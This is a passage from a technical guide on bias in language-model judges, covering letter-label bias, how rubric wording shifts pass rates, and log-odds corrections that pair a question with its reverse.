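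Letter labels can introduce their own bias. With A and B, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer on 98.6% of the tickets and was right on 51.4%. Swapping the two letters raised its accuracy to 83.7%, so it could apply the rule, but a preference for one answer had hidden this. For Qwen2.5 7B, the swap changed accuracy by only 3 percentage points.

Neutral names work best for questions with two fully defined options. On ordinary classification tasks, where the names are informative, replacing them with A and B lowered the same Laya version's accuracy from 0.849 to 0.797. On questions with three to sixteen options, Sun and colleagues found that using letters as names cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. The two definitions should also be equally specific. When Azizi and colleagues defined the second option only as "none of the above applies", models leaned towards the first.

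When an option's name conflicted with its definition, the models Azizi and colleagues tested tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so a confidence threshold won't catch these errors. A developer can check for the problem without labeled data by sending the same request twice with different option names and comparing the probabilities.

### When the wording changes the criterion

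If the judge gives the advice about the stairs a lower probability after the developer adds "clearly" to the doctor item, the judge is probably working as intended, and correcting the difference would be a mistake.

Changes to the criterion can matter far more than the choice of judge. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had Claude models check security reports about simulated cloud systems. A report passed only if every checklist item got a yes. Three judges passed 96% to 100% of the correct reports when the checklist had six hand-written items per system, but only 0% to 4% when it had twelve items written by a model. Combining the items into one paragraph, or scoring each from 1 to 5, changed the results by only a few points.

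The model-written items required things that the task did not, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Even if each of ten items wrongly fails only 5% of correct responses, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of correct responses pass all ten.

The researchers found a similar effect on answers that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. A judge passed 81% of the faithful answers when it gave an overall verdict, and 41% when it used ten general items. One item ruled out any inference that the source didn't directly support. More than half of the faithful answers to questions failed this item, although human annotators had accepted the light inference that such answers need.

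None of these experiments compares strict and lenient instructions on the same items. The closest evidence comes from a general quality scale of 1 to 5, on which only a 5 counted as a pass. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct security reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%. Apparently, strictness varies by judge when the standard is vague, and specific items remove most of that variation.

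### Correcting the bias with the reverse question

If the criterion stays the same and only answer bias differs, a developer can estimate the bias by asking both the question and its reverse. Let θ be the log-odds that the judge would give to "met" without any bias. Suppose the bias adds the same constant β to the log-odds of yes in both questions. For the reverse question, yes means "not met", so θ changes sign but β doesn't:

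L₁ = θ + β (original question)

L₂ = −θ + β (reverse question)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes β, and adding them removes θ:

θ = (L₁ − L₂) / 2

β = (L₁ + L₂) / 2

For the advice about the stairs, L₁ is ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41 and L₂ is ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39. Half the difference is 0.90, which the logistic function turns into a corrected probability of 0.71. Half the sum is −0.49, so this judge is biased towards answering no.

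A constant shift in log-odds changes a probability most when it is near 0.5. A bias of −0.49 moves 0.50 to 0.38 but moves 0.99 only to 0.984. Huang observed the same pattern in the moral dilemmas, where the two wordings disagreed most when the model leaned only slightly toward one answer and agreed when it strongly favored one. He fitted a logistic curve with a constant shift to these answers, which treats the bias in the same way.

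A simpler method is to average the two probabilities of "met", 0.60 and 0.80, which gives 0.70. The methods differ more when one answer is extreme. If the judge gives 0.99 to the original question and 0.30 to the reverse, the log-odds method gives 0.94 and the plain average gives 0.85.

Like Platt scaling, removing a constant bias keeps the responses on an item in the same order but changes which ones fall above a fixed cutoff. It also makes items with different biases easier to compare. It doesn't correct overconfidence, so the developer still needs labels to check the result.

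### When the pair misleads

If the bias is β₁ on the original question and β₂ on the reverse, the corrected log-odds are wrong by (β₁ − β₂) / 2. For example, if the bias is −0.49 on the original and +0.49 on the reverse, the error is −0.49, the same as before the correction. The two answers would also look consistent, because their probabilities of yes would add up to 1.

A judge that is too strict about the criterion, rather than biased towards the word "yes" or "no", rejects the claim whether that means answering yes or no. The models in Braun's experiment may have done this. Only reference labels can reveal this kind of bias.

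The correction also fails if the judge's probability doesn't change when the question is negated. Azizi and colleagues reversed yes/no questions in seven tasks, including three on unfair contract terms. Every decision model they tested scored above chance on the original questions and about equally far below chance on the reversed ones, as would happen if it returned the same probability for both. If a judge always gives a question and its reverse the same probability, such as 0.60, the corrected probability is 0.50 for every response, however clear. A developer can check for this without labels by testing whether, across many responses, the probability of yes on the reversed question falls as the probability of yes on the original rises.

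The two questions must also be exact opposites. *Does the response fail to tell the user to see a doctor?* implies that it should have done so. If a user asks only how many calories a banana contains, a judge might reasonably answer no to both questions, giving yes a probability of 0.02 each time. The correction would turn this into 0.50, although the response plainly doesn't mention a doctor. *Does the response leave out any advice to see a doctor?* avoids that implication. Saving β for each response helps catch such pairs, because an unusually large value often means that the questions were not true opposites.

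The correction is also harder to apply when the judge reasons first, because the verdict token's probability is then usually close to 0 or 1. Suppose a judge answers yes to the original question with a probability of 0.999 and yes to the reverse with 0.99. The corrected probability is 0.76, but it depends entirely on the difference between 0.999 and 0.99, which means little after reasoning. The contradiction between the two answers is more useful than the corrected probability. To get a meaningful figure, the developer would have to average the probability for each question over several runs before converting to log-odds.

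### Alternatives to asking twice

A developer can instead label the options A and B and decide at random, for each response, which letter means "met". The bias then cancels on average over many responses, which is enough for estimating an overall compliance rate if the bias is modest. It doesn't cancel for any single response. With a bias of −0.49 towards A, two responses that should both get 0.71 could get 0.60 and 0.80, depending on which letter means "met". For decisions about single responses, asking with both assignments and averaging the log-odds is better. That removes a preference for a letter but not a leaning towards yes or no in the question itself.

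*Contextual calibration*, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates the bias from a content-free input, such as an empty text. The developer divides the probabilities for the real input by those for the empty one and renormalizes, which is equivalent to subtracting the empty input's log-odds from the real input's. If the judge gives yes a probability of 0.38 on an empty input, the bias is −0.49 and the 0.60 becomes 0.71, as with the paired questions. This takes only one extra call per rubric item, because the same estimate applies to every response.

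Contextual calibration works poorly for checklist items, because the question often has a correct answer even when the response is empty. An empty response doesn't tell the user to see a doctor, so a good judge might give yes a probability of 0.02. Treating that as bias would raise the 0.60 to 0.99. Azizi and colleagues also distinguish a fixed preference for an option, which contextual calibration targets, from a tendency to follow an option's name instead of its definition. An empty input can't measure that tendency, which appears only when the name and definition can conflict.

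If the interface does not return token probabilities, a developer who knows the bias can still correct the verdicts with the token-score setting that Plaud and colleagues used. Adding 0.49 to the score for Yes would cancel a bias of −0.49.

With labelled responses, choosing one wording and keeping it fixed is usually simpler. The developer tries several wordings on those responses, keeps the best, and fits a recalibration to its probabilities. Platt scaling would also remove a constant bias, so each response then needs only one question. The developer should confirm the choice on new labels. With 100 labels and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the best of five equally good wordings could look almost 5 points more accurate than it is.

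Freezing the wording also means not letting a model revise it unsupervised. When Asgari and colleagues had a model review a hand-written checklist for gaps and ambiguities, the model added requirements, such as advice on how to fix each problem, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%.
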